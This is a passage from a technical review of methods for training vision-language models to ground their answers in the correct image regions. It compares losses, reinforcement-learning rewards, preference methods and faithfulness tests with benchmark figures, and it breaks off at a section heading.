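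SEA needs no boxes because it gets its labels from CLIP. For each patch, it finds the words in a list that best match CLIP's representation of the patch, then picks one at random, favouring the closest matches. The contrastive loss pulls the patch's visual token toward the language model's vector for that word and away from the vectors for other patches' labels. SEA also computes the loss in the opposite direction, comparing each word with the visual tokens. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so SEA takes only one patch from each small window and keeps only one patch per label in each batch.

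Synonyms can still be used as negatives, because SEA removes only identical labels. A more serious problem is that SEA could pass CLIP's own errors on to LLaVA, such as the association Kim and colleagues found between "frisbee" and dogs.

In a comparison by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, LLaVA trained with SEA scored 63.2% on GQA, against 62.0% for the original model. On POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in the image, it scored 87.60%, against 86.23% for the original. SEA also did little damage to the language model, which scored 46.4 on MMLU, a text-only test of knowledge, compared with 47.1 before any visual training. When Yin and colleagues skipped the stage that trains the adapter, the MMLU score fell to 38.9.

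### The Logit Lens Loss

SEA aligns visual tokens before they enter the language model, and later layers can still change them. The Logit Lens Loss (LLL) of Esmaeilkhani and Latecki supervises them after the last layer instead. It uses the logit lens, which converts a visual token's vector into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. If P is the set of all visual tokens, P′ the set of tokens that overlap the object's box, and p(v | s) the probability of word v at token s, then

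L_LLL = (1/|P′|) Σ −log p(v | s), over tokens s in P′
 + (1/|P∖P′|) Σ −log(1 − p(v | s)), over tokens s outside P′.

The first term raises the word's probability inside the box and the second lowers it outside. If the object is absent, only the second term applies, and it covers the whole image. The full training loss is L_NTP + 0.5 L_LLL, where L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the answer.

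The table shows the loss for the word "knife", using the same four values as before. The last column shows how strongly each token's loss pushes the raw score for "knife" up or down, after averaging within each group.

| Visual token | Position | Probability of "knife" | Loss | Push on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blade | Inside the box | 0.50 | 0.69 | Up 0.25 |
| Cutting board | Inside the box | 0.10 | 2.30 | Up 0.45 |
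| Orange | Outside | 0.40 | 0.51 | Down 0.20 |
| Bowl | Outside | 0.02 | 0.02 | Down 0.01 |

The averages are 1.50 inside and 0.27 outside, which gives an LLL of 1.76 and adds 0.88 to the training loss. The orange correctly loses support, but the strongest push is on the cutting board in a corner of the knife's box. A diagonal knife fills only a small part of its box, so training with LLL can create a new wrong association while removing an old one. AMC's margins would allow a low value in that corner.

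Small objects make this worse because the tokens inside and outside the box are averaged separately. If 12 of LLaVA's 576 visual tokens lie in the box, each counts 47 times as much as a token outside it.

For a longer phrase such as "a woman in a blue shirt", LLL selects the nouns and adjectives and averages the losses for "woman", "blue" and "shirt". The probabilities at a token can't add up to more than one, so the average loss is lowest when each word gets a third. The loss inside the box therefore can't fall below about 1.10, even if the token represents all three words perfectly.

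Competition between words also affects synonyms. The LLL paper says that training a token toward "cat" does not suppress "kitten", but *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) says that it can. The later paper is right about the probabilities, which must sum to 1. If "cat" rises from 0.4 to 0.9, "kitten" can have at most 0.1, even if its raw score rises too.

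### Better object detection, almost unchanged question answering

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki trained LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without LLL. They kept the vision encoder and the unembedding matrix fixed and trained the projection layer and small added matrices in the language model. For POPE, they used about 160,000 questions of the form "Is there a knife in the image?", covering 80 kinds of object. For the other tests, they combined general instruction data with the RefCOCO datasets, in which phrases such as "the left gray car" describe objects in photographs.

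| Model | Training | POPE | GQA | VQA v2 | Overlap of map and object | Pointing error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 86.23% | 62.0% | 78.8% | 59.4% | 13.60 |
| LLaVA | Ordinary | 90.03% | 61.9% | 78.9% | 61.2% | 12.95 |
| LLaVA | With LLL | 92.40% | 62.1% | 79.0% | 67.8% | 9.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 86.77% | 60.4% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 7.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Ordinary | 90.50% | 60.5% | 80.6% | 65.1% | 6.95 |
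| Qwen2.5-VL | With LLL | 93.87% | 60.7% | 80.9% | 71.2% | 6.30 |

On POPE, LLaVA made 24% fewer errors with LLL than with ordinary fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5-VL made 35% fewer. On GQA, LLL raised each model's accuracy by only 0.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning, which could easily be chance.

POPE is a favourable test for LLL because the loss lowers the probability of "knife" at every visual token when a training image contains no knife, and POPE tests whether a model can tell that such objects are absent. The gain also depends on the settings. Qwen2.5-VL scored 93.87% with LLL applied to the last layer, but 90.86% with it applied to the top four layers, hardly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. A weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5 gave 92.41%. These settings were compared on POPE itself, so the headline result is the best of several attempts on the same benchmark.

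A fairer test used Qwen2.5-VL trained only on RefCOCO data. It scored 87.90% on POPE with LLL and 86.30% without it, so about half of the advantage remained when the training questions no longer resembled the test. Results were also encouraging on the pointing task, where the models had to write the coordinates of an object's centre, using new images and kinds of object absent from the training data. LLL reduced LLaVA's median error by 29% and Qwen2.5-VL's by 9%, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

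GQA may show little improvement because most of its questions require the model to select the right object and work out its attributes or relations, not just detect an object. Another possible reason, offered by Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, is that their instruction data had no boxes and so contributed nothing to LLL.

### Do the answers depend on the trained map?

The map's better overlap with objects is weak evidence of better grounding, because LLL trains that map. The model may not use the improved link when it answers.

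The model can't use the trained vectors directly when it answers. In the last layer, the position that predicts the answer reads the visual tokens' vectors from the previous layer. The model then turns that position's vector into a word without reading the visual tokens' final vectors. Replacing them all with zeros would erase the map but leave every answer unchanged. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show that the ordinary loss has a gradient of exactly zero for these final vectors. They give this as a reason to add LLL, but it also means that the model doesn't need a good map to give a good answer.

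LLL can still help indirectly, because it also changes the weights of earlier layers. These layers may have to preserve more information about the knife so that the last layer can represent "knife" in the right place, and the model can use that information when it answers. The gains on POPE and in pointing suggest that something like this happens. If so, one might expect LLL to work at least as well when applied to earlier layers, but applying it to layers 13 to 16 gave 91.37% on POPE, less than applying it to the last layer. This result is not decisive, because the unembedding matrix fits vectors from earlier layers poorly.

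Esmaeilkhani and Latecki motivate LLL by arguing that visual tokens lose their connection to the image as they mix with text. This explanation needs qualifying because, in the models they describe, the image comes before the question. The visual tokens can therefore mix with one another and with any instructions before the image, but not with the question or the answer.

The later paper tested whether the locations highlighted by a different map, Angular Relevance, matter to the model when it locates objects described by RefCOCO phrases. For each image, the researchers took as many of the top-scoring patches as the object covered and replaced them with an average patch. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 77.4%, compared with 87.6% when they replaced the same number of random patches, so the map finds patches that matter. But removing the object should make it harder to locate even if the model links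 the word to its region poorly. Showing that training made answers depend more on the right patches would require running the same test before and after training and comparing the drops in accuracy.

### Training the angle between a word and a visual token

Angular Relevance measures the cosine of the angle between a visual token's final vector and the unembedding vector of a word. Unlike the logit lens, it ignores the length of the visual vector, so a few tokens with very long vectors can't dominate the map. It also has no softmax, so "cat" and "kitten" can both score highly at the same token.

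On RefCOCO's validation set, replacing the logit lens with Angular Relevance raised the overlap between map and object from 63.2% to 66.2% on the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL. Part of the apparent weakness in the model's word-object associations therefore came from the measurement. LLL had raised the logit-lens figure to 71.2%.

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki also turned the measure into a training objective, the Angular Object-Aware Loss (AOL). If α is the angle between the two vectors and m is a margin of 0.5 radians, the loss for a token on the object is

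g = [cos m − cos(α + m)] / (1 + cos m),

and the loss for a token elsewhere is 1 − g. As in LLL, AOL averages the two groups separately. The margin keeps the training signal from fading as the angle approaches zero. AOL uses the object's exact outline instead of its box, which avoids most of the problem with the cutting board.

It may push background tokens too far, though. If the vector for the bowl is at a right angle to the one for "knife", the two are unrelated, which seems reasonable, but the loss is still 0.28. The loss reaches zero only when the bowl's vector points almost directly away from "knife".

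After training with AOL, the overlap on RefCOCO rose to 73.4%. Using outlines from a segmentation model instead of human annotations gave 69.6%, so the method can work without manual labels, but less well. The training also transferred to new kinds of object. On ImageNet categories with no counterpart in the training data, overlap rose from 33.5% to 51.6%, compared with 35.2% after ordinary fine-tuning.

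AOL scored 81.2% on VQA v2, against 80.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 89.87% on POPE, against 87.50%. The LLL paper reported a POPE score of 86.30% for an apparently similar control, Qwen2.5-VL with ordinary fine-tuning on RefCOCO. The two controls differ by 1.2 points, about half of AOL's gain on POPE, so small differences between these papers are hard to interpret.

Some recent losses are meant to preserve visual information without using words. The AOL paper describes two of them. VIRAL keeps the model's visual features close to those of a separate vision model, and ROSS trains the model to reconstruct the image. These losses may preserve information about the knife for the language model, but they do not train it to connect that object with the word "knife".

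### Training attention from the answer to the image

Attention is a more direct target than the final visual vectors, because the answer does receive information through it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, supervised the attention from the last token of the answer to the image. Their loss, KLAL, is the KL divergence from a target map P to the model's attention Q, averaged over all L layers:

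L_KLAL = (1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ⁽ˡ⁾).

Here i runs over the visual tokens, and Q⁽ˡ⁾ is the average over the heads in layer l. Suppose the target gives two knife tokens 0.45 each and two other tokens 0.05 each, while the model gives the same four tokens 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The divergence for that layer is 0.58, and it falls as attention moves to the knife tokens.

The target maps come from existing annotations or from the geometry of artificial images. For an object with a bounding box, the software marks the patches along the box's horizontal or vertical midline, depending on the box's shape, and blurs the result. A diagonal knife would cross this line only near its centre.

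The researchers tested KLAL on tasks that require precise vision. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL:

| Task | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With KLAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 47.62% | 62.64% | 70.23% |
| Decide whether a line connects two nodes | 49.62% | 53.82% | 62.21% |
| Point to a red square in a grid | 6.12% | 28.57% | 44.90% |
| Point to an object in a photograph | 16.79% | 26.28% | 35.77% |
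| Draw a box around a described object (RefCOCO) | 90.05% | 90.65% | 91.45% |

Unlike HINT's gains on VQA-CP, the gain on connected nodes can't come from guessing typical answers, since "yes" and "no" are equally common and the question gives no useful hint. The grid result is less certain because most of the accuracies reported for that task are whole multiples of 1/49, which suggests a test set of only about 49 images. KLAL's gain over ordinary fine-tuning would then amount to eight images.

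Training with KLAL also transferred between the two pointing tasks. After training on the grid, a model scored 21.98% on photographs with KLAL and 16.05% with ordinary fine-tuning. The second score is slightly worse than the original model's. A control with random target maps, like the one that undermined HINT, would show how much of KLAL's benefit comes from using the correct locations.

Better attention does not prove that the answer relies on the right evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues warned that a model can attend to the right region without using the information there. The KLAL results also include the opposite case. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL counted line crossings correctly 62.64% of the time, although the tokens at the crossings received less attention than the average visual token. The model evidently could get the information in another way.

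KLAL also does not constrain the total attention on the image. Before computing the loss, it rescales the attention on the visual tokens to add up to one. If an answer gives 2% of its attention to the image, and three quarters of that goes to the knife, its loss is the same as if the image had received 80%, distributed in the same way. The loss therefore does not directly correct the problem raised in the paper, which is that answers give too little attention to visual tokens.

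*GRIT* (2026) supervises individual words in a model's written reasoning about text-heavy images. During reinforcement learning, a correct answer normally makes every word that led to it more likely, including words with no basis in the image. GRIT blocks the training signal for words it identifies as badly grounded. It also scores each response by how much attention is on the image and how concentrated that attention is. Neither measure depends on whether the attention is in the right place, so a response can score as well with attention concentrated on the orange as with attention concentrated on the knife.

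## Rewarding generative models for correct evidence

A reward that depends only on the final answer can't separate a "yes" based on the knife from a "yes" based on the orange. Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question, as *Saliency-R1* did. If response i receives a reward rᵢ, training makes it more or less likely according to

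Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose two responses to "Is there a knife?" both correctly answer "yes" and give coordinates for a box around the supposed knife. One box overlaps the true box by 0.7, while the other overlaps it by 0.1 and lies mostly on the orange.

| Response | Reward for the answer | A | Reward for the answer plus half the overlap | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
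| Box on the knife | 1 | 0 | 1.35 | +1 |
| Box mostly on the orange | 1 | 0 | 1.05 | −1 |

The answer-only reward scores both responses equally, so training favors neither. Adding half the overlap to the reward reinforces the better-grounded response. But dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference, so overlaps of 0.11 and 0.10 would also give +1 and −1. The values also depend on the other responses in the group. With a third response that answers "no" and gets no reward, they become 0.95, 0.43 and −1.38, so training also reinforces the response that pointed at the orange.

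*Evidence-RL* (2026) states formally that a reward computed only from the question and the answer cannot show whether the answer came from the relevant evidence or from a shortcut. Using a more capable judge does not change this. However, the argument applies only to single responses. Over many questions, a model that follows the rule "fruit on a table means yes" earns less reward than one that looks for the knife, provided that enough training images show fruit without knives.

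### Requiring the model to state a location

Fan, He and colleagues (2025) used *GRIT*, unrelated to the 2026 method of the same name, to train models to write boxes in their reasoning. The model earns half a point for each of two correctly marked stages of reasoning, and another half point if the reasoning contains at least one correctly formatted box. A correct answer earns one point from a GPT-4o judge, plus up to 0.1 for wording close to the reference. On counting questions, the model can earn another half point for writing the right number of boxes. None of these rewards depends on where the boxes are, so the two responses in the example would earn the same total.

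The training set contained only 20 questions with their images and answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 72.9% on VSR, a test of spatial relations, and from 55.4% to 62.8% on GQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 20 questions scored slightly higher on GQA (64.6%), and its boxes overlapped the annotated regions almost as well (0.475 against 0.485).

In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked "Is there a knife in the image?" about a picture of a pot of soup. It correctly answered "no", but added that the knife's coordinates "would be outside the image area". It had apparently learned to mention coordinates in its reasoning even when there was nothing to locate.

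Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, required every reasoning step to refer to a point in the image. Their model, ViGoRL, first learned from about 30,000 examples, which a larger model produced by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. They then trained it with a weighted sum of two rewards, one for the correct answer and one for the right format with valid coordinates. As with GRIT, the model can earn the format reward even if its coordinates point to the wrong place.

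For spatial reasoning, the reinforcement learning used 32,000 questions from the SAT-2 dataset. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on SAT-2's validation set, compared with 50.0% for a model trained with answer-and-format rewards but without the initial examples. A fairer control used the same procedure without coordinates and scored 58.7%. On BLINK, which ViGoRL had not trained on, the scores were 48.5% and 45.4%, each with a margin of error of 2.3 points.

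The requirement also changed the reasoning. ViGoRL examined an average of 3.5 regions per question, compared with 1.7 for the control without coordinates. People judged that 72.8% of its points correctly marked the region the text described. This supports the accuracy of the points but does not establish that the answers depended on them.

### Rewarding the right location

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable Evidence Enhanced Visual Grounded Reasoning*, added a reward for the location itself. Their model, TreeVGR, starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and writes boxes before it answers. The reward is

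R = R_answer + R_format + ½(recall + precision).

Recall is the average overlap between each annotated object and the best-matching box the model wrote. Precision is the average overlap between each written box and the best-matching object. If the knife is the only annotated object and the model writes two boxes with overlaps of 0.7 and 0.1, recall is 0.7 and precision is 0.4, which average to a location reward of 0.55. Writing only the better box would raise the reward to 0.7.

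The researchers trained TreeVGR on 30,000 difficult questions from the training set of V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, and 7,000 counting questions about drone images. They tested several versions on V\* and on their own TreeBench, which has 405 questions about crowded scenes. All versions started from the same model, which had already learned to write boxes:

| Reward | TreeBench accuracy | TreeBench box overlap | V\* accuracy |
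|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 23.4% | 76.4% |
| Answer and format | 38.0% | 27.2% | 87.9% |
| With recall only | 0.0% | 78.3% | 0.0% |
| With precision only | 45.4% | 20.6% | 89.5% |
| With recall and precision | 50.4% | 44.0% | 91.1% |

The model rewarded only for recall listed boxes endlessly and never reached an answer. When rewarded for both recall and precision, TreeVGR answered about 50 more TreeBench questions correctly than with only the answer and format rewards. The V\* results are less informative because the training questions came from the same source as the benchmark.

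*An LMM for Precisely Grounding Elements in Documents* (2026) applies a similar reward to documents, using a weighted average of answer correctness and overlap. The example at the start of this section is equivalent to giving the answer two thirds of the weight, because multiplying every reward by the same number does not change A.

Rewarding overlap with an annotated box can also penalise valid evidence. *SER* (2026), a method for answering questions about videos, notes that several regions may support the same answer and that annotators may have marked only one. It therefore uses a second model to check each claim against the part of the video it cites. This avoids the penalty, but any errors by the second model affect the reward.

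### Whether the answer used the stated box

A model can write the correct box and then answer without using it. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* checks for this with a randomisation test that replaces each coordinate as soon as the model writes it and makes the model continue from the altered text. Changing the coordinates after the model has finished would miss some of their influence. For example, if the model had already written that the knife is to the left of the orange, that conclusion would remain.

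TreeVGR's accuracy fell by 3.19 points on the counting benchmark CountQA, but by 0.17 and 0.21 points on two spatial benchmarks and 0.08 on V\*. Outside counting, its answers evidently did not depend on the correct numbers.

This result is compatible with the gain on TreeBench. Learning to write good boxes may improve how the model finds objects internally, which can improve its answers even if it doesn't use the written coordinates. The test did not include TreeBench, so TreeVGR may depend more on the coordinates there. TreeVGR's initial training also included 4,700 examples with a random box inserted, followed by the sentence "Wait, this box seems to be wrong", so it may ignore a random box even if it would use a correct one.

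The TreeVGR paper, which predates this test, defends written boxes with experiments on six other models. Hiding the annotated objects lowered accuracy on TreeBench by 5.2 to 21.0 points, and supplying the true boxes as text raised it by 2.5 to 6.9 points. Models can therefore benefit from correct coordinates, but neither experiment tests whether they use the boxes they write. Wang, Li and colleagues also show examples where attention matched the written boxes, and one failure where the box was accurate but the model's general knowledge overrode the image.

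Fan and colleagues checked attention differently, by removing the boxes from the first part of GRIT's reasoning and letting the model write the rest again. Attention to the image was lower without the boxes. This suggests that writing boxes makes the model attend more to the image, though not necessarily to the right place.

Training can make a model use its coordinates more. In the randomisation-test study, Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on 6,368 carefully checked examples, and random coordinates then lowered its accuracy by 2.5 to 4.2 points on the four benchmarks. When all the coordinates in the training examples were randomised, this dependence almost disappeared on the spatial benchmark that was checked, but overall accuracy hardly changed except on counting.

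They also trained a text-only version on the same reasoning before coordinates were added. After reinforcement learning, the version with coordinates scored 3.4 points higher on CountQA but 5.5 points lower on VSR, and it had no significant advantage on any of the nine spatial and perception benchmarks. ViGoRL did beat its control without coordinates, but it also examined about twice as many regions, so the coordinates may not explain the whole difference.

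### Whether the answer used the crop

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that crop and enlarge parts of the image. When the researchers replaced the crops with pictures of the wrong place, accuracy on V\* fell by 1.05 points for DeepEyes and 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. When they instead inserted mistakes into the written reasoning, it fell by 13.09 and 8.20 points. They blame rewards that encourage models to make crops without checking what the crops show. But they kept the written reasoning fixed when they changed the crops, so it could still contain what the model had learned from the originals, and the test may underestimate how much the crops mattered.

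Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided this problem by returning random crops while the model was still reasoning. These are their results on V\*:

| Model | No crops | Requested crops | Random crops | Runs with random crops that reached the crop limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
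| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes performed no better with its crops than without them, and wrong crops did not hurt its performance. Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 clearly responded to the crops. In their reasoning, they often noted that the returned picture did not match the request, and they kept asking for new ones. But Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse with random crops than with none, so most of its loss came from the disruption rather than missing evidence. Forcing the models to answer at the limit recovered only part of the loss.

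To measure a single crop's contribution, the researchers held the preceding reasoning fixed and compared the effect of the real crop with that of a random one. Almost no effect was found for 81% of DeepEyes's crops and 56% of Qwen3-VL-8B's. However, Qwen3-VL-8B already strongly favoured the correct option before 64% of its crops, which left little room for improvement. A crop with no effect may therefore have been unnecessary rather than ignored.

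On the crowded scenes of *VisualNeedle*, by contrast, replacing the crops with black images lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 31.22% to 8.33% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.00% to 12.00%.

*VGR* (2025) reports a related test on a model that receives the visual features of a selected region a second time. Random features caused large drops in score even when the written box was correct. Randomizing the box as well changed scores by at most 0.4 points on each of six benchmarks, so the model seems to have relied on the returned features and hardly at all on the written coordinates.

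### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

In response to their finding, Liu and colleagues added a reward for useful crops. A response earns a bonus if a separate model can answer the question from the crops alone, and the bonus is larger if the crops are smaller than the group's average. Without the size condition, the trained model learned to crop very large areas, sometimes the entire image. After training with the full reward, wrong crops lowered accuracy on V\* by 3.66 points, more than twice the drop for Pixel-Reasoner, but mistakes in the text still lowered it by 17.80 points. The reward depends on whether another model can answer from the crops, so it does not guarantee that the trained model uses them.

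*Evidence-RL* builds a small deletion test into the reward instead. It replaces the visual tokens of a region Ω with the average of their neighbours and measures how much the response's log-probability falls:

s(Ω) = log p(response | image) − log p(response | image without Ω).

It does this for a region that probably contains the evidence and for several others of similar size. The reward is then

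m = tanh[(s_evidence − mean s_others) / (standard deviation of s_others)]
R = R_answer × ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1m.

Here is an invented case with the knife as the evidence region:

| Response | Fall without the knife | Falls without three other regions | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, relies on the knife | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Correct, relies on the orange | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.07 |
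| Wrong, relies on the knife | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reward separates the two correct responses without requiring either to state a box. But it gives the wrong answer a higher score than the correct answer that relied on the orange, although the paper describes correctness as the dominant part of the reward. The formula also depends on choosing the right evidence region, and the researchers used COCO object boxes, which were not drawn for particular questions.

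For counting questions, 90% of the groups contained identical answers with different rewards, compared with only 5% for questions about whether an object was present. The method would therefore rarely favor one correct answer to "Is there a knife?" over another.

Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's by only 1.3 points. Qwen3.5-9B scored 73.8% with the method, against 61.2% for a control trained only on correctness. That gap probably overstates the benefit, because the control's score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions, fell from 66.2% before training to 36.0%.

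A variant that scored the whole reasoning earned higher rewards during training but did slightly worse on average. It had shortened its reasoning on counting questions to a mean of 3.6 tokens, mostly object names. The researchers therefore score only the final answer.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses masking to find the words in a response that depend on the annotated evidence. A correct response earns a bonus if the model attends to the image at least about twice as strongly when writing those words as when writing the others. Trained this way on 19,200 examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO on the same data. The bonus counts attention to any part of the image, so a response can still earn it when the model attends to the wrong object.

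### Preferring an answer because of the image

Preference optimisation normally shows a model one image with a better and a worse response. The model can learn to prefer the better one from its wording alone. Image-conditioned methods keep the response fixed and change the image. *mDPO* (2024), which *HII-DPO* (2026) credits with pioneering this approach, uses a loss of the form

L = −log σ(β[log π(y | v, q)/π₀(y | v, q) − log π(y | v′, q)/π₀(y | v′, q)]).

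Here y is the response, q is the question, v is the matching image, and v′ is an image that supports the response less well. π is the model being trained, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, β sets the scale, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the response is "There is a knife", β is 0.1, and the original model gives the response a log-probability of −4 whether or not the knife is in the picture.

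| Effect of training | Log-probability with the knife | Log-probability without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −4 | −4 | 0.69 |
| More likely for both images | −2 | −2 | 0.69 |
| Less likely without the knife | −4 | −9 | 0.47 |
| Less likely for both images | −6 | −12 | 0.44 |

The loss does not fall if the sentence becomes more likely whatever the image shows. However, the loss is lowest in the last row, even though the correct sentence has become less likely there. To address this weakness, *mDPO* adds an "anchor" that discourages drops in the preferred response's probability.

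What the model learns also depends on the second image. The model can satisfy the loss by recognising a kitchen if v′ is a beach, but if v′ is the same kitchen without the knife, it has to detect the knife or traces of the edit. *HII-DPO* builds such images by removing prominent objects, and finds that models may still describe the missing object because it fits the scene. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) uses pairs of images that differ only slightly, each with its own text. Because the edited image is the right match for one of the texts, the model can't just reject every edited image.

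*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) masks an important object, restores it in stages, and trains the model to rank the resulting images by how visible the object is. This requires no annotations beyond ordinary preference data. *LPOI* reports fewer hallucinations than earlier preference methods on three benchmarks, including Object HalBench, which checks descriptions for objects that are not in the image. *mDPO* also reports fewer hallucinations on three benchmarks and with models of different sizes.

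Better response pairs can also reduce hallucinations. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) compares variants of an image to find objects that consistently appear, then uses those objects to write better and worse responses. Its method reduced hallucinations by 24.5% on Object HalBench and 35.7% on AMBER's measure of falsely mentioned objects, compared with the best previous results. A drop in hallucinations after image-conditioned training therefore does not by itself show that changing the image was necessary.

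*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) warns that the models used to edit and check images can introduce biases and visible artifacts, and that training on several images takes more computation.

Hallucination rates can also fall because a model's descriptions name fewer objects. If a description names ten objects and two are not in the image, the error rate is 20%. If it names only the four most obvious ones, the rate may fall to zero, but the description may leave out the knife. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) addresses this loss of object coverage in preference-trained models.

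## Checking whether the repair worked

Higher accuracy after a repair can also mislead, because the model may only be guessing better. Five checks, in this order, help to establish whether a repair made the model rely on the knife instead of the orange:

| Step | What to do | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train a control with the same loss and random annotations | The loss helps whichever regions it favours |
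| 2 | Report training accuracy as well as test accuracy | The model gained on the test by forgetting what it had learned |
| 3 | Measure grounding with a method that the loss does not use | Training improved only the measurement |
| 4 | Test the same model on shifted data | The model still relies on the typical answers in its training data |
| 5 | Repeat the comparison over several random seeds | The gain came from a lucky run |

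### What the controls should show

The control in step 1 comes from Shrestha and colleagues, who found that training on random regions raised accuracy as much as training on relevant ones. HINT trained on relevant regions and HINT trained on irrelevant or random ones were both right or both wrong on 90–92% of the test questions, compared with 84% for HINT and ordinary UpDn. The versions of HINT therefore improved mostly on the same questions, which makes it unlikely that they reached the same accuracy in different ways.

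A control trained on random annotations can also make a method look too good, because wrong annotations may harm the control. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS leads this control by 10.5 points out of distribution, but leads a model trained with randomly hidden regions by only 4.7. The smaller figure is the fairer estimate of what the annotations added, since that model had also learned to handle missing regions.

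UpDn lost much of its training accuracy when trained with HINT, and Shrestha and colleagues argue that a well-grounded model should not need to do so to perform well on the test. A drop can also mean that the model memorised fewer individual questions, which would be harmless. Holding out some questions whose answer patterns match the training set helps to distinguish the two explanations. If accuracy falls on those questions too, the model has lost something useful.

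### Grounding after the repair

HINT trains input gradients, so a better gradient map after HINT is weak evidence. FPVG removes regions instead. Reich and colleagues applied it to three versions of UpDn on GQA:

| Model | Accuracy, all regions | Accuracy, relevant regions only | Accuracy, irrelevant regions only | Well-grounded answers (FPVG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57.99% | 58.51% | 44.32% | 25.44% |
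| UpDn with HINT | 57.95% | 57.88% | 42.98% | 26.03% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.01% | 63.71% | 43.25% | 32.58% |

HINT had almost no effect, while VisFIS improved grounding by seven points. Even so, 66% of the correct answers after VisFIS were badly grounded, down from 73%.

FPVG is not fully independent of VisFIS, because the sufficiency loss in VisFIS trains the model to answer from only the relevant regions, and one of the FPVG runs tests the same task. Accuracy in that run rose by 5.2 points, while accuracy with only the irrelevant regions fell by 1.1. Because the model improved mainly at the task it was trained on, it would be useful to add a test with swapped objects.

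FPVG scores also depend on the detector, which affects which regions count as relevant and even which questions FPVG can score. With regions from another detector, VinVL, UpDn reached 33.19% without any grounding loss. This is about as high as VisFIS's score, but because the detectors differ, it doesn't show that UpDn is equally well grounded. Reich and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the score of a reference model such as UpDn for each new detector.

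FPVG scores also depend on the rule for matching regions to annotations. In Reich and Schultz's experiments, infusion raised LXMERT's out-of-distribution score from 25.7% to 33.1% when a relevant region only had to be in the right place, and from 12.5% to 18.9% when it also needed the right name and attributes. Scores can only be meaningfully compared if they use the same rule.

Judging differences of this size requires several training runs with different seeds. Reich and colleagues trained each model five times on a smaller, rearranged version of GQA. The median out-of-distribution FPVG score was 19.3% for UpDn, 19.6% for HINT and 25.2% for VisFIS, and every run was within one point of its model's median. HINT's 0.3-point gain over UpDn is therefore within the variation between runs, while VisFIS's 5.9-point gain is well outside it.

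Results can vary much more between runs on small datasets. On VQA-HAT, VisFIS with ordinary detector output averaged 30.8% on familiar answer patterns, compared with 22.4% for plain UpDn, but one of its five runs was 12 points from the average. A single run could therefore have given far too high or too low an estimate of the improvement.

### Why accuracy and grounding can move separately

Finding the right object is only part of answering a question. A model can find the knife and call it a fork, or miss the knife and still guess the right answer. Reich and Schultz argue that answering without shortcuts requires both grounding and correct reasoning, so improving only one may not raise accuracy.

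Models differ in how well they use the objects they find. MMN is a transformer that first translates the question into a small program. On the rearranged GQA data, it gave 1.21 correct answers for every wrong one when its grounding was good, compared with 0.77 for UpDn. MMN therefore had higher out-of-distribution accuracy (36.5% against 30.8%) despite a slightly lower FPVG score.

Even a real improvement in grounding may add little accuracy. In the same data, UpDn correctly answered about 44% of the well-grounded out-of-distribution questions and 30% of the badly grounded ones. VisFIS raised the share of well-grounded questions by about six points, which would have added only 0.8 points of accuracy if the accuracy within each group had stayed the same. VisFIS gained 2.6 points, so most of its gain came from better answers within each group.

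Grounding can also improve while accuracy falls or stays the same. When Reich and Schultz trained their smaller LXMERT with VisFIS on ordinary detector output, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 64.2% to 60.9% on questions with complete information, while FPVG rose from 25.7% to 26.8%. On VQA-HAT, adding VisFIS to infused training raised UpDn's out-of-distribution FPVG from 21.4% to 33.5%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%.

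### Shifted tests that a model can pass without the object

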